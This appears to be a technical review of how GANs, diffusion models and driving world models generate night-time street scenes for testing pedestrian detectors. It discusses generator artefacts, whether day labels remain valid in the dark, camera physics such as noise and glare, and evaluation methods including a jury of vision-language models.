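Translation to night has to remove the effects of sunlight. The shadow of a parked car should disappear, and street lamps and headlights should cast new ones in other directions. CycleGAN has no loss that directly enforces this. The cycle loss may even discourage it, because F must restore the daytime shadow exactly where it was, which is easier if G leaves a faint trace of it. A leftover shadow can make a test too easy if it outlines a car that would be hard to see on a real night.

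Lights are also difficult because a day photograph rarely shows which windows, street lamps or headlights would be on after dark, so the generator has to predict this from other scenes. It may leave a street lamp unlit or put a bright spot where there is no lamp. A tester can't correct these errors by brightening or darkening the whole image, because a pedestrian's visibility depends on where the light falls.

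Generators also add objects. Boulahbal trained a CycleGAN on images from RobotCar, a dataset recorded in Oxford, and found poles in the generated night scenes that were not in the day ones. The network's design allows this because the night discriminator never receives the day image, so it cannot detect that a pole is new, and F can remove the pole when it converts the scene back to day. In a test, an added pole could hide a pedestrian, or the detector could misclassify the pole as one, and the tester would count either result as the detector's error.

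Boulahbal tried to reduce such errors by training the generator together with a network that prepares night images for segmentation, the task of naming the class of every pixel. Training the two together raised the score from 0.52 to 0.57, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with training them separately. However, the test images were also generated, and the reference labels came from running the segmentation network on the original day images, so correctly labelling a pole the generator had invented would have counted as an error.

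Small objects can fade into the background because they contribute little to the losses. A distant pedestrian 10 pixels wide and 25 tall makes up 0.2% of a 360 × 360 crop, so training puts little pressure on the generator to draw her accurately. Some loss of contrast is correct because people are harder to see at night, which makes it difficult to tell a pedestrian who is properly dark from one the generator has smeared.

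Xu and colleagues list other common faults of GANs, including missing features, lopsided shapes and fairly regular noise. They tried to keep detectors from relying on such patterns by also training them on day images converted to night and back. A tester could also run a detector on such converted images. If it scores much worse on them than on the originals, the generator's artefacts are affecting it even without darkness.

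### When the condition has little effect

The discriminator of a conditional GAN may also ignore the condition. Boulahbal tested this with pix2pix, which he trained on 2,975 Cityscapes images to turn maps of object classes into street images. He then stopped training the generator and kept training the discriminator until it was as accurate as possible. When he gave the discriminator real photographs paired with maps of other streets, it accepted 99.9% of the pairs, though it should have rejected them all. It had learned to recognise real photographs but not to check whether they matched their maps.

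The remedy was to add mismatched pairs to the training and teach the discriminator to reject them:

added terms = E[log(1 − D(x′, y))] + E[log(1 − D(x′, G(x)))]

Here *y* is a real photograph, *x* is the map given to the generator and *x′* is a map of a different street. The discriminator then rejected 91.9% of the mismatched real pairs. Boulahbal also tested the change on estimating distances from images, where it reduced the average error over six runs from 0.352 to 0.304 on a logarithmic scale.

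Neither experiment involved night images, and pix2pix has a second loss that pulls its output towards the correct image, so its output can follow the map even when its discriminator doesn't check whether the two match. But the experiment shows that giving a network a condition doesn't guarantee that the network will use it. A network conditioned on night could produce an image only slightly darker than the original, and doing well on such an image wouldn't show that a detector works at night.

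### Learning night requires real nights

Both AttGAN and CycleGAN learn what night looks like from photographs taken at night. The photographs don't need boxes around cars or pedestrians, but someone has to record them and separate them from the daytime ones. Mukherjee and colleagues had 19,178 night crops of cars. Xu and colleagues had 1,800 night images of their own, in addition to those used to train the network they started from. They chose night as their example of a missing condition partly because they had enough night images to study. Fog and rain occurred too rarely in their eight hours of driving for meaningful analysis.

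The 2022 AttGAN experiments had few real examples of some weather conditions. BDD100K's training images included 5,549 labelled as snowy and only 130 as foggy, and many of the snowy ones looked much like clear ones. Mukherjee and colleagues decided that they had too little real snow. They instead trained the snow generator on clear images and on images with artificial snow from another dataset, so it learned to imitate the artificial effect.

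They then tested a classifier, trained on real clear and snowy crops, on both real and generated snow. Its F1 for cars was 0.90 in real snow and 0.91 in generated snow, and Mukherjee and colleagues took such similar scores as a sign that the images were realistic. For people, though, F1 was 0.76 in real snow and 0.68 in generated snow, and for traffic lights it was 0.67 and 0.59. Large objects were about as hard to classify in generated snow as in real snow, while smaller ones were harder, although the two test sets may also have differed in other ways.

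The Kitware experiment with wildlife cameras showed that the choice of night photographs matters as well as their number. Similarly, a generator trained only on dry, well-lit highways has no examples of wet, unlit side streets to learn from. These networks mostly save the work of labelling night images and of finding the same street by day and by night, but they still need photographs of each kind of night they are meant to generate.

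Diffusion models have largely replaced GANs in image generation, and many current editors accept written instructions, so testers no longer have to train a separate network for each condition. Ruck and colleagues gave four such editors 40 clear-day street images and had three vision-language models judge the results. The judges accepted 96% of the night images from each of the two best editors but only 18% from the worst, which made its scenes too dark. The comparison included no GANs, so it doesn't measure how much night generation has improved. Testers can now request night scenes without collecting any night photographs, but they know less about which night images the model learned from.

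## Controlling the scene with diffusion models and world models

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise in small steps. To train one, software adds noise to a photograph, and a neural network estimates what the software added. The noisy image is

x = √a × photograph + √(1 − a) × noise

where *a* runs from nearly 1, for an almost clean photograph, to nearly 0, for almost pure noise. At *a* = 0.25, the photograph has a weight of 0.5 and the noise a weight of 0.87. The training loss, which Jeong, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *FrozenDrive*, also use for their generator of driving scenes, is the squared difference between the noise and the estimate:

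loss = E‖noise − ε(x, c)‖²

Here ε(x, c) is the network's estimate of the noise in the image *x* under a condition *c*, such as the text "a street at night". The network also receives the noise level, which the formula omits. To generate an image, software starts from pure noise, subtracts part of the estimated noise and repeats this a few dozen times.

Diffusion models train more steadily than GANs because they learn from a fixed target, while a GAN's generator learns from a discriminator that keeps changing. But this doesn't solve the lack of matching day and night photographs of the same street. A diffusion model conditioned only on text can produce a plausible night street, but it needs further controls to produce the night version of a particular street.

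Most current models work on compressed images to save computing time. Stable Diffusion, the open image generator inside FrozenDrive, shrinks each side by a factor of eight. FrozenDrive generates 800 × 448 pixel images, which are 100 × 56 cells in compressed form, and enlarges them to 1,600 × 900 pixels. Each cell therefore covers about 16 × 16 pixels of the final image. A cell holds several numbers, so some finer detail survives, but a distant pedestrian may be only one or two cells wide.

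### How strongly the condition applies

During training, software leaves out the condition for some of the examples, so the network learns to estimate noise both with and without it. The user can then exaggerate the difference between the two estimates:

guided estimate = ε(x, ∅) + s[ε(x, c) − ε(x, ∅)]

The symbol ∅ stands for an empty condition, and *s* is the guidance strength. Suppose the estimate for one value in the image is 0.20 without the text and 0.30 with it. At *s* = 0, the text has no effect and the guided estimate is 0.20. It rises to 0.30 at *s* = 1 and 0.50 at *s* = 3. Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans introduced this method, called classifier-free guidance, in 2022.

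Raising *s* makes images fit the text more closely but also makes them more alike, and very high values tend to produce harsh contrast and garish colours. At a low setting, a request for night may return something closer to dusk. At a high setting, every image may show the same black sky, bright lamps and shiny road, so 300 images would cover less of the condition than 300 varied ones would. Jeong and colleagues found a possible sign of this when they used a network that matches images with text to score their generated night images. These fitted written descriptions of night slightly better than real night photographs did (0.275 against 0.266). Two competing generators also scored above the real photographs, although the datasets differed.

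Guidance also slows generation, because the network has to run twice at each step. *HelloWorld* (2026), which describes a generator of driving video, uses *s* = 3 in its full model and *s* = 1 in a faster version. At *s* = 1 the formula reduces to ε(x, c), so the network only has to run once per step.

### Text, masks, outlines and layouts

The simplest control is a written instruction for changing an existing image. *RealWeather* (Ning, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the image editor FLUX.2 to remove rain, snow and fog from video frames. Much of each instruction lists what the editor should not change, such as the road layout, the shapes of vehicles and the positions of pedestrians. The fog instruction also tells the editor not to add buildings in places the fog had hidden. The editor can still violate these instructions because the text influences the whole image without fixing any part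 of it.

A tester can limit the change to one region by marking a rectangle, called a mask, which the model repaints to fit both the text and the surroundings. *RareCrafter* (2026) uses masks to add strollers, suitcases and motorcycles to real street images. It first estimates distances in the image and finds a free patch of road or pavement. It then places a rectangle there, copying its size from the bounding box of a real object of the same kind at a similar distance, and the model paints the new object inside. In early trials, the model sometimes filled the rectangle with convincing road and no object. Painting was also unreliable in very small rectangles, so RareCrafter enlarges every rectangle by a fixed margin.

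Edge and depth maps, which record outlines and distances, control the shapes in a generated image. ControlNet adds a second network that processes such a map and feeds the result into the image generator, whose own weights stay fixed. The maps contain no colours, so a pedestrian's outline looks the same whether her coat is black or white. Ning and colleagues report that generators relying on these maps can lose vehicle colours, road textures and distant details.

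The maps can also carry over traces of the old condition. Ning and colleagues had to erase puddles and snowbanks from their maps, because the generator would otherwise have drawn them again in a scene meant to be dry. Similarly, an edge map of a sunny street includes the outlines of shadows that should disappear at night.

Object boxes and road layouts let the tester control what is in the scene. FrozenDrive takes a map of lanes, crossings and road edges, along with a three-dimensional box for each object, and projects them into each camera's view. The generator receives a separate mask for each category, such as pedestrians or cars, showing where that category appears. It also receives a depth map, the camera's identity, the car's movement since the previous frame, and text that sets the light and weather.

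### Keeping the traffic and changing the light

When a tester changes only the light in a recorded scene, the generator must preserve every traffic participant for the existing labels to remain correct. AttGAN and CycleGAN had no correct night image to learn from, and Ning and colleagues faced the same problem with weather. To solve it, they took real videos of rain, snow and fog, removed the weather with other generators, and trained RealWeather to turn the cleaned videos back into the originals. The model therefore always learned to reproduce a real recording from an artificial input. In later rounds, the model itself generated more realistic inputs.

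Ning and colleagues then trained the model to preserve the scene. A segmentation network labeled the lane markings, pedestrians and vehicles before and after the translation, and training rewarded the model more when the two sets of labels overlapped more. The average overlap rose from 0.54 to 0.69. Some of the remaining difference may come from the segmentation network, which may not label the same objects identically both times.

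They calculated this reward at *s* = 0, where the text has no effect and the model tends to leave the weather as it is, so any lost pedestrian is an error. When the text has an effect, a pedestrian might be harder to find because the rain correctly hides them. This distinction would matter even more at night, because a generator rewarded for keeping pedestrians easy to find in the dark would learn to draw them too clearly, making the test too easy.

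### Placing a participant who was not there

A pedestrian who was not in the recording has no label to carry over, so her label comes from the position the tester requested. That label is correct only if the generator draws her there.

Jeong and colleagues tested this on nuScenes, a public dataset recorded with six cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. They generated new images from the dataset's own object boxes and maps, then ran UniAD, a driving system trained on real images, on both versions:

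| Object | AP on real images | AP on generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic cone | 55.3% | 49.7% |
| Car | 56.9% | 38.6% |
| Pedestrian | 44.0% | 29.5% |
| Motorcycle | 38.8% | 10.0% |
| Bicycle | 36.1% | 9.2% |

The boxes are the same in both columns, so the differences come from the images. FrozenDrive may have drawn the objects badly, left them out or put them in the wrong place, or UniAD may perform worse on generated images in general. Either way, a tester who treated the generated scenes as equivalent to real ones would give UniAD a quarter of the bicycle score it gets on real images.

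These scores already include a correction for rare objects. FrozenDrive multiplies the loss at each pixel of an object by

weight = 1 + 0.02 × (all objects ÷ objects of that class)

which is 1.05 for cars, 1.10 for pedestrians and almost 3 for bicycles. Without it, the score was only 1.9% for bicycles and 25.3% for pedestrians. The correction helps, but bicycles make up 1% of the labelled objects in the training data, and the generator still draws them poorly.

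Labels from masks have a different weakness, which is that they can be much bigger than the object. RareCrafter, for example, uses its enlarged box as both the region to repaint and the label. That may be acceptable for training, which is what RareCrafter is for, but it can make a test inaccurate. If a pedestrian is 24 pixels wide and 68 tall, and her label has an extra eight pixels on every side, a detector that draws a perfect box around her gets an overlap of 0.49, which counts as a miss. A tester therefore has to fit a tighter box after generating her.

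### A pedestrian in dark clothes, 30 metres ahead

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a detector finds a pedestrian in dark clothes crossing an unlit road 30 metres ahead. At 30 miles an hour, the car would reach her in about 2.2 seconds. The tester starts with a daytime image of a road that is clear 30 metres ahead and has no street lamps, because a generator might light any lamps in the image.

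The next step is to work out where she should appear. For a camera with a focal length of 1,200 pixels,

size in pixels = 1,200 × size in metres ÷ distance in metres

At 40 pixels per metre, a person 1.7 metres tall and 0.6 metres wide in mid-stride is 68 pixels tall and 24 wide. If the road is flat and the camera is 1.5 metres above it, her feet are 60 pixels below the horizon and the top of her head is 8 pixels above it. The box around her is an input to the generator and also serves as the provisional label.

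In FrozenDrive's compressed image, she would be about four cells tall and one and a half wide. If the generator draws her more than eight pixels (less than one cell) to the left or right of the requested position, even a perfect detection overlaps the label by less than 0.5 and counts as a miss.

The other controls have to agree with the box. FrozenDrive makes its depth map from lidar recordings of the original scene. If the tester adds a pedestrian to the layout but not to the depth map, the depth map still shows an empty road, and the generator receives contradictory inputs. HelloWorld reports that text, layout and camera movement can also conflict in its model, and that no fixed rule determines which has priority.

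The pedestrian's clothes are harder to specify. The layout mask contains only her category, and a prompt such as "a pedestrian in a black coat" applies to the whole image, so the coat may end up on someone else. Repainting a masked region works better. Each prompt in *RareCrafter* describes a single object, including its materials, and leaves out weather and lighting so that the model takes them from the surroundings.

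Adding the pedestrian before changing the light is safer. On a road that is already dark, the region to repaint would be nearly black, and a pedestrian in dark clothes might be hard to distinguish from the empty road. RareCrafter rejects an image if another detector cannot find the added object. On a dark road, this check would tend to remove the faint pedestrians that make the test worthwhile. In daylight, the tester can easily check her coat and position and draw a tight box around her. An editor then turns the whole image into night, so that the headlights can fall on her and the road together.

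Low beams normally light a person's legs more than the head. The tester can ask for this lighting in the text prompt but cannot set it directly, so the generated scene may not show it. Ning and colleagues describe a similar limitation in RealWeather, whose users cannot choose where snow or puddles appear.

Repeating the process with different starting noise produces different coats, postures and lighting. But 20 versions of the same street are not 20 independent encounters because, like neighbouring video frames, they show largely the same scene.

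### From one picture to a drive

A camera running at ten frames a second records 22 frames in the 2.2 seconds before the car reaches the woman. If software generated each frame separately, her coat could change from one frame to the next, and two cameras with overlapping views could show different people.

FrozenDrive uses self-attention, in which each patch of an image draws on information from other patches, to keep its videos consistent across cameras and over time. Each patch can draw on all six cameras and the previous frame. When Jeong and colleagues removed the link to the previous frame, FVD, a measure of how far generated videos differ from real ones, rose from 144 to 174. When they removed the link between cameras, UniAD's score for finding the drivable area dropped from 56.5% to 51.9%. They acknowledge that FrozenDrive is still less consistent over long periods than recent models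 designed for video.

*HelloWorld* generates seven camera views together and measures how well they agree. When two cameras see the same point, their known positions determine a line in the second image on which the point must lie. The error is the point's distance from that line, capped at eight pixels. It averaged 1.7 pixels in real video, 3.5 in the faster version of HelloWorld and 6.5 in NVIDIA's Cosmos-Transfer2.5. An object can lie on the correct line and still be at the wrong distance from the cameras, so a low error doesn't guarantee a correct scene.

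The camera also has to follow the requested path. The HelloWorld paper compares the requested path with the camera path estimated from each generated video. The error was 1.9 metres for the faster version of HelloWorld and 8.9 metres for Cosmos-Transfer2.5, which does not take the path as a separate input. An error of 1.9 metres matters little when the pedestrian is 30 metres away, but at 10 metres it could make her almost a quarter taller in the image than in her label.

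### Responding to the car

FrozenDrive and HelloWorld are world models, which here means generative models that produce driving video, and sometimes lidar, in response to actions, layouts or text. A closed-loop test cannot use a drive generated in advance, so HelloWorld generates the drive in short blocks, each based on the frames so far and the car's next movements. It adds each block to the history before generating the next. Any mistakes also enter the history, so the team also trained the model on damaged frames and on its own output.

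The team connected HelloWorld to Alpamayo 1.5, an open driving model. Alpamayo plans a path from the generated images, HelloWorld generates what the cameras would show along that path, and the cycle repeats. The team presents examples of such drives but says its system is not a validated closed-loop simulator. HelloWorld doesn't model the car's mechanics or the reactions of other traffic. If the car in the example failed to brake, the pedestrian would keep walking as planned unless another program changed her movements.

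Speed is also a practical limit. The faster version of HelloWorld takes 143 seconds on eight graphics processors to produce and save a clip of about six seconds. At that rate, generating 299 encounters would take about 12 hours, far less than the 16,600 hours needed to record them. RealWeather generates about 2.5 frames a second on eight processors, so its 25-frame-a-second video takes about ten times as long to generate as to play.

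Many self-driving cars also use lidar, so a test of the whole system has to include it. HelloWorld generates lidar data from its seven camera images. On recorded scenes, the generated distances were off by 2.2 metres on average. Generated images have no real scan for comparison, and the team cautions that good results from recorded images may not carry over to generated ones.

Deriving lidar data from camera images is more questionable at night. Lidar supplies its own light, so a real scanner can detect a pedestrian who is barely visible to the cameras. A generator working from dark images may have too little information to include that pedestrian in the lidar data. The test would then underrate a car that uses both sensors, because its simulated lidar would miss someone real lidar could detect.

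Waymo announced its own world model, adapted from Google DeepMind's general world model Genie 3, on 6 February 2026. Waymo (2026) lists three controls: the car's driving actions, the scene layout and language. Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) reports that the company expects the model to help extend its robotaxi service to more markets.

The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* describes control through driving actions, scene layout and text. Engineers can use driving actions to replay a situation and see whether the car could have handled it differently. The layout controls cover roads, traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users, while text sets the time of day and weather or describes an entirely new scene. The model produces both camera and lidar data, and can turn ordinary dashcam video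 into what Waymo's sensors would have recorded. Waymo's examples include a tornado and an encounter with an elephant. The Decoder notes that the company published no benchmark results or independent evaluation, so outsiders cannot tell how closely the generated scenes match real ones.

GAIA-2, from the British company Wayve, offers similar controls. According to *HelloWorld*, it generates several camera views from the car's motion, the state of other road users, road features and labels describing the scene. NVIDIA's Cosmos-Transfer accepts combinations of depth maps, segmentation maps, lidar and road maps. HelloWorld and RealWeather both started from another NVIDIA model, Cosmos-Predict2.5.

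### Night in the training data

A generator is more likely to draw night correctly if it has learned from real night driving. The systems differ in this respect:

| System | Night in its driving data |
|---|---|
| FrozenDrive | Yes, 2,863 of 27,608 samples |
| HelloWorld | Yes, a small share of the clips |
| RealWeather | Not a target; trained for rain, snow and fog |
| Waymo World Model | Not specified in The Decoder's account |

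Jeong and colleagues stress that FrozenDrive can generate conditions absent from the driving data, but this is true of snow and not of night. They kept Stable Diffusion's weights fixed to retain what it had learned from other photographs. In their comparison, generators retrained on driving data produced weaker snow.

HelloWorld's source recordings were 70% daytime. When the team cut 1.9 million clips to about 500,000, it limited the common conditions but exempted night. The paper shows the same streets by day, at night and on a rainy night, but only as examples.

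RealWeather also produces darker scenes with headlights when the text prompt specifies night. Ning and colleagues attribute this to the NVIDIA model they started from, which suggests that its training data included night driving. They too give only examples of night scenes, and their measurements cover only fog, rain and snow.

Jeong and colleagues did measure whether generated night images are useful, but for training. They trained SparseDrive, a system that detects objects and plans a path, on normal daytime scenes, replacing some of them with generated night versions. They then tested it on 12 real night scenes from nuScenes:

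| Source of night images in training | mAP | Average path error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6% | 1.40 m |
| Day images with hand-made filters | 7.4% | 1.24 m |
| DriveArena | 8.9% | 1.09 m |
| MagicDrive-V2 | 12.7% | 1.11 m |
| FrozenDrive | 18.2% | 0.93 m |

DriveArena and MagicDrive-V2 are competing generators. FrozenDrive's images improved detection far more than the filters did, so they must share something with real nights beyond darkness. But the comparison includes no system trained on real night images, so we can't tell how much of the possible improvement FrozenDrive achieved. FrozenDrive had also learned from real nights in nuScenes, and part of the gain could reflect that dataset's particular streets and cameras. The path error is an open-loop measure and has the weaknesses that Wagner and colleagues found. These figures don't show whether a detector would score the same on FrozenDrive's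 night images as on real ones.

### Learning night from a simulator

A developer without suitable night recordings can train a generator on simulated images instead. Shapiro and colleagues used a diffusion model to make their matching CARLA replays look more like photographs, and trained a GAN called DAUNIT to turn the clear version into the adverse one. DAUNIT could then convert real daytime photographs, and their original labels still applied.

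The diffusion model worked from maps of object classes. The blending that restored the simulator's bicycle riders follows a simple formula:

blended pixel = w × diffusion pixel + (1 − w) × simulator pixel

The weight *w* lies between 0 and 1 and is low for objects that the diffusion model draws badly. Blending was necessary. A detector trained with simulator images reached an average precision of 29.9% over all conditions, but adding unblended images from the main diffusion model lowered this to 20.6%.

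The method from Shapiro and colleagues does not require collecting or labelling a large set of night drives. They describe it as needing no data from the target condition, which is nearly true. They did use 20 unlabelled real images of each condition to match the colours, and the diffusion model had almost certainly learned from some night photographs in its original training.

The cost of this convenience is that the GAN learns night mostly as CARLA draws it, including its street lamps, headlights and reflections. The researchers trained detectors on clear images plus images from each version of the method, and tested them on the real night images in ACDC:

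| Images added to the clear ones | Night AP |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adjustments, such as brightness and blur | 22.0% |
| Simulator and GAN | 22.1% |
| Simulator, diffusion (ControlNet) and GAN | 21.5% |
| Simulator, diffusion (main model) and GAN | 20.8% |
| Real images of all conditions | 25.6% |

The diffusion step lowered the night score, and the best version of the pipeline did no better than ordinary image adjustments. The differences between the first four rows are small for a test with only 106 night images, although each figure averages five training runs.

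Segmentation results were similar. Training on clear images alone gave a night score of 57.8%. Ordinary adjustments raised it to 60.6%, and the final mixture, which included those adjustments, reached 60.5%. Real adverse images brought it to 62.1%.

Simulated pairs thus keep the traffic the same, but in these experiments, training on them prepared the detector for real nights no better than simple image adjustments did. The method is most useful to testers who have no real night footage, but without that footage they cannot check the generated images against real ones.

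## Checking that a generated night scene is a fair test

A generated night image is a valid test image if it looks as the street would on a real night and the labels from the day image are still correct. Either requirement can fail without the other. Ruck and colleagues had three vision-language models judge edited street images and classified the reasons for each rejection. For imgaug, a software library that edits images by fixed rules such as lowering the brightness, 97.5% of the classifications were for unrealistic appearance alone. The cars and pedestrians were still in place, so the labels were correct. For Qwen Image Edit Plus, one of the best editors, two-thirds were for changed contents alone. In one case it drew convincing fog but removed a black car and a white van, so a detector tested on that image would be marked wrong for not finding them.

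A van missing from the generated image is easy to notice when the original is beside it. It is harder to tell whether the missing van is an error, because even a correct night image may hide things that were visible by day.

### A pedestrian no camera could record

In the day photograph of the pedestrian in dark clothes on an unlit road, her coat has a brightness of 40 and the road behind her 48, on the usual scale from 0 to 255. If the generator makes this part of the scene 100 times darker, the values become 0.40 and 0.48. Ordinary image files hold only whole numbers, so both round to 0. No detector can find her in that image, and brightening it won't restore the difference between her coat and the road. Her label still marks a box around her, so the scoring software counts a miss.

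If the generator renders 20 of 100 labelled pedestrians as black pixels, and the detector finds 90% of the other 80, the detector's recall is 72%. Even a perfect detector could not exceed 80%. Training the detector further to find those 20 would teach it to draw boxes on black pixels.

SOLO, the method in *Sun Off, Lights On* (Tzevelekakis, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), turns day photographs into night scenes. The paper acknowledges that a dark region of such a scene may contain objects of several classes with no visible boundary between them, so the labels from the day photograph may not match anything that can be seen.

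However, a pedestrian beyond the reach of the headlights may also be invisible in a real night image, so the tester cannot simply require that everyone stay visible in a generated one. Annotators draw no box around a person they can't see in a real night image, but a generated image keeps the boxes from its day version. Suppose the generator were perfect, the same 20 of 100 pedestrians were invisible in both the real and generated images, and the detector found 72 of the other 80. Its recall would be 90% on the real images, where only those 80 are labeled, and 72% on the generated ones, where all 100 are, an 18-point gap caused by the labels alone.

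A test of a camera-based detector should leave out any pedestrian who is invisible in the generated image, because nothing in the detector's input reveals her. She is still in danger, though, so a test of the whole car, including its headlights and lidar, should include her.

Dark Zurich, a set of 201 labelled night images, separates these two cases through a labelling process described in *Map-Guided Curriculum Domain Adaptation and Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Semantic Nighttime Image Segmentation* (2020). Annotators first worked from the night image alone and marked every region they could not identify with certainty. They then labelled as much of those regions as they could using a day photograph from nearly the same position. About a quarter of the pixels with a class label (90.2 million of 366.8 million) were in the marked regions. Labelling night images without such help is unreliable.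 About 70% of the 345 night images in BDD100K with a label for every pixel had severe labelling errors, such as sky labelled as building.

The paper also proposes a score that allows a segmentation network to decline to name a pixel:

UIoU = (TP + TI) ÷ (TP + TI + FP + FN + FI)

TP, FP and FN are the numbers of pixels correctly assigned to a class, wrongly assigned to it and missed. TI is the number of pixels the network left unlabeled that the annotators could not identify either, and FI is the number it left unlabeled although they were clear. Suppose pedestrians cover 1,000 pixels, of which 250 are indiscernible. A network that labels 700 correctly, misses 50, leaves the 250 unlabeled and has no false positives scores 0.95, compared with 0.70 if the 250 counted as misses. If it also leaves unlabeled 100 of the pixels it could have labeled correctly, its score drops to 0.85, so a network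 cannot raise its score by leaving difficult but visible pixels unlabeled.

People testing detectors could adapt this procedure. Someone who hasn't seen the labels would look for pedestrians in the generated image and in a brightened copy. The scoring software would then ignore the box around any pedestrian that person couldn't find. The day image, which is already labeled, would replace the second photograph.

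The opposite error is a pedestrian who is too bright. If the generator darkens the road to 0 but leaves her coat at 40, she stands out more than she did by day. Her label is correct and the detector finds her, although it might have missed her on a real night. This error is harder to notice than an impossible miss because testers usually look into failures, and anyone who opens the image of an impossible miss will see that there is nothing to find. Few people check the detector's successes.

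### What darkness does to a camera image

How bright a pedestrian should look in a night scene depends on the lamps, the distance, her clothes and the camera. *ISETHDR* (Liu, Shah and Wandell, 2024) simulates the whole path of light from the lamps to the sensor. It reports that headlights and street lamps can be 100,000 times brighter than dark areas nearby, a wider range than most cameras can capture in one exposure. Over large parts of a night scene, a camera with small pixels and a 16-millisecond exposure collects only a few dozen photons per pixel.

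Photons arrive at random, so a pixel that collects *N* on average varies by about √N. At 36 photons, the variation is 6, or 17%. At 10,000 photons, which is more like daylight, it is 1%. If the road sends 36 photons to each pixel and a pedestrian's coat sends 30, the difference is no larger than the noise in a single pixel. A nearby pedestrian covers hundreds of pixels, so she may still be visible as a patch, but a distant one only a few pixels wide can disappear. A night image translated from a daytime one starts with little noise, so the generator has to add noise of the right strength in the right places.

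The light from a headlight weakens roughly with the square of the distance, so a pedestrian 60 metres away receives about a quarter of the light she would at 30 metres. Sunlight falls equally on both positions during the day, so a translation network that receives only the day image has to infer her distance from cues such as size before it can darken her correctly.

Glare is light that scatters at the edge of the lens opening and on dust and scratches, and it can hide a pedestrian in front of a headlight. Some software pastes a picture of glare onto a finished image. Liu and colleagues object that the pasted glare will usually have the wrong strength, because an ordinary image doesn't record the lamp's true brightness. A lamp ten times too bright for the camera and one a thousand times too bright both appear as plain white. The spread of real glare also depends on the lamp's shape and size,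 but pasted glare does not vary with them.

Exposure time affects what a camera can record. Liu and colleagues photographed a cyclist in front of headlights with a Google phone, and simulated a similar scene with a motorcyclist. Both riders became easier to see as the exposure rose from 5 to 40 milliseconds, but at the longest exposure the glare spread and covered much of them. They also simulated a sensor in which each pixel had an additional detector, 100 times less sensitive than the main one, and the motorcyclist remained visible despite the glare. Whether a pedestrian is visible therefore depends on the camera and its settings, so a night image generated in the style of one camera may be a poor test for a car with another.

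Long exposures also blur anything that moves. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres a second covers 6 centimetres during a 40-millisecond exposure. In a camera with a focal length of 1,200 pixels, this causes a blur of 2.4 pixels at 30 metres and 7 pixels at 10 metres. Day photographs need much shorter exposures, so when a generator turns one into a night scene, the pedestrian stays too sharp unless the generator adds the blur.

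Image translation imitates these effects from examples without calculating any of them. Tzevelekakis and colleagues found that CycleGAN left some daylight in the scene, painted the night sky light blue, added red glows and left the cars' lamps off. ControlNet drew a better sky, but it left street lamps and traffic lights unlit, gave the images a violet tint and lost the original surface textures. In *Map-Guided Curriculum Domain Adaptation*, a CycleGAN trained on crops of 256 × 256 pixels also changed the overall light too little. When it was trained on whole images, reduced in size, a segmentation network that learned from its output scored 40.2% on real night scenes, up from 37.1%.

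### Calculating the light instead

SOLO replaces the imitation with a calculation. From one day photograph, existing networks estimate the distance, orientation and colour of every surface, and software builds a three-dimensional model of the street. Another network finds lamps that are off by day, in 16 categories. The software removes the sun and switches lamps on at random, with probabilities that depend on the type of lamp. The two headlights of a car, for example, can share the same settings. It also adds the headlights of the car carrying the camera. Ray tracing then works out how much light leaves each point towards the camera, which in simplified form is:

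light to camera = light emitted + sum over lamps of (reflectance × light received × cos θ)

Here θ is the angle between the incoming light and the line perpendicular to the surface. Under the same headlights, a coat that reflects 4% of the light sends back a tenth as much as one that reflects 40%. The physics therefore makes dark clothing look dark, provided the software has estimated its colour correctly. Finally, SOLO sets the exposure and adds glare and noise.

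Several parts of this calculation are still guesses. The lamp colours come from 60 photographs of a grey card under real street lighting, but Tzevelekakis and colleagues chose the ranges for lamp strength themselves. The network that estimates materials was trained on indoor scenes and estimated shininess poorly, so they left out mirror-like reflections, which means a wet road would not reflect headlights as it should. They also don't describe adding motion blur.

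To compare SOLO with other methods, they trained a segmentation network on labelled day images that each method had turned into night, along with 400 unlabelled real night images. They then tested it on 500 real night images from ACDC:

| Method | Average over all classes | People |
|---|---|---|
| No translation | 60.6% | 66.0% |
| ControlNet | 59.7% | 64.0% |
| CycleGAN | 62.2% | 66.3% |
| SOLO | 63.0% | 64.3% |
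| Fourier adaptation | 63.4% | 67.6% |

Fourier adaptation is the crudest method in the table. It gives the day image the broad pattern of light and colour of a real night photograph but leaves lamps off. Tzevelekakis and colleagues suspect that it did slightly better than SOLO because SOLO's images are darker, so some of the labels cover objects that can't be seen. The lower score for people fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. In a simplified version of SOLO, switching every lamp on in white light made almost no difference to the score (53.5% against 53.6%), which they attribute to the extra brightness making up for the loss of realism. An image's usefulness in training is therefore weak evidence that it is a valid test, because brighter images can be better for training a network, while a test image has to be as dark as the real night.

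*NPSim* describes a similar process that needs no real night data. It relies on people to mark the unlit lamps, but suggests training a network to mark them instead. Tzevelekakis and colleagues did much the same for SOLO, marking the lamps in 350 images by hand and using a network for another 653.

Liu and colleagues avoid having to estimate a street from a photograph by building one in software, so they know the position and material of every object. They render each of their 2,000 scenes four times, lit only by the sky, by headlights, by street lamps or by other lamps such as tail lights. Light from separate sources simply adds up, so any mixture is a weighted sum:

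total light = w₁ × sky + w₂ × headlights + w₃ × street lamps + w₄ × other lamps

Lowering the first weight turns day into night without another rendering. A tester could dim the sky in measured steps to find the light level at which a detector fails, in the physical units that ISO 34503 calls for. Because the simulator calculates the light before the camera adds noise, the tester could also check whether a pedestrian differs from her background by more than the noise, and ignore her label if she doesn't. But the scenes have limited variety, as they are all country roads with 30 models of pedestrians. Liu and colleagues also checked the night images against real photographs only by eye.

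### A jury of vision-language models

Ruck and colleagues at the London company Advai wanted an automatic check that scales to thousands of images. In their March 2026 study, they used six methods to turn each of 40 clear-day images from ACDC into fog, rain, snow and night scenes, which gave 960 images. Two methods were the rule-based libraries imgaug and albumentations. The other four were generative editors: Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google, Qwen Image Edit Plus from Alibaba, GPT-Image-1 from OpenAI and Flux Kontext from Black Forest Labs.

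The jury consisted of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model saw the edited image alongside its original and accepted the edit only if the condition looked real and the edit had preserved the contents of the scene. The models also judged 40 real images of each condition, but only for realism, because these had no day version to compare against.

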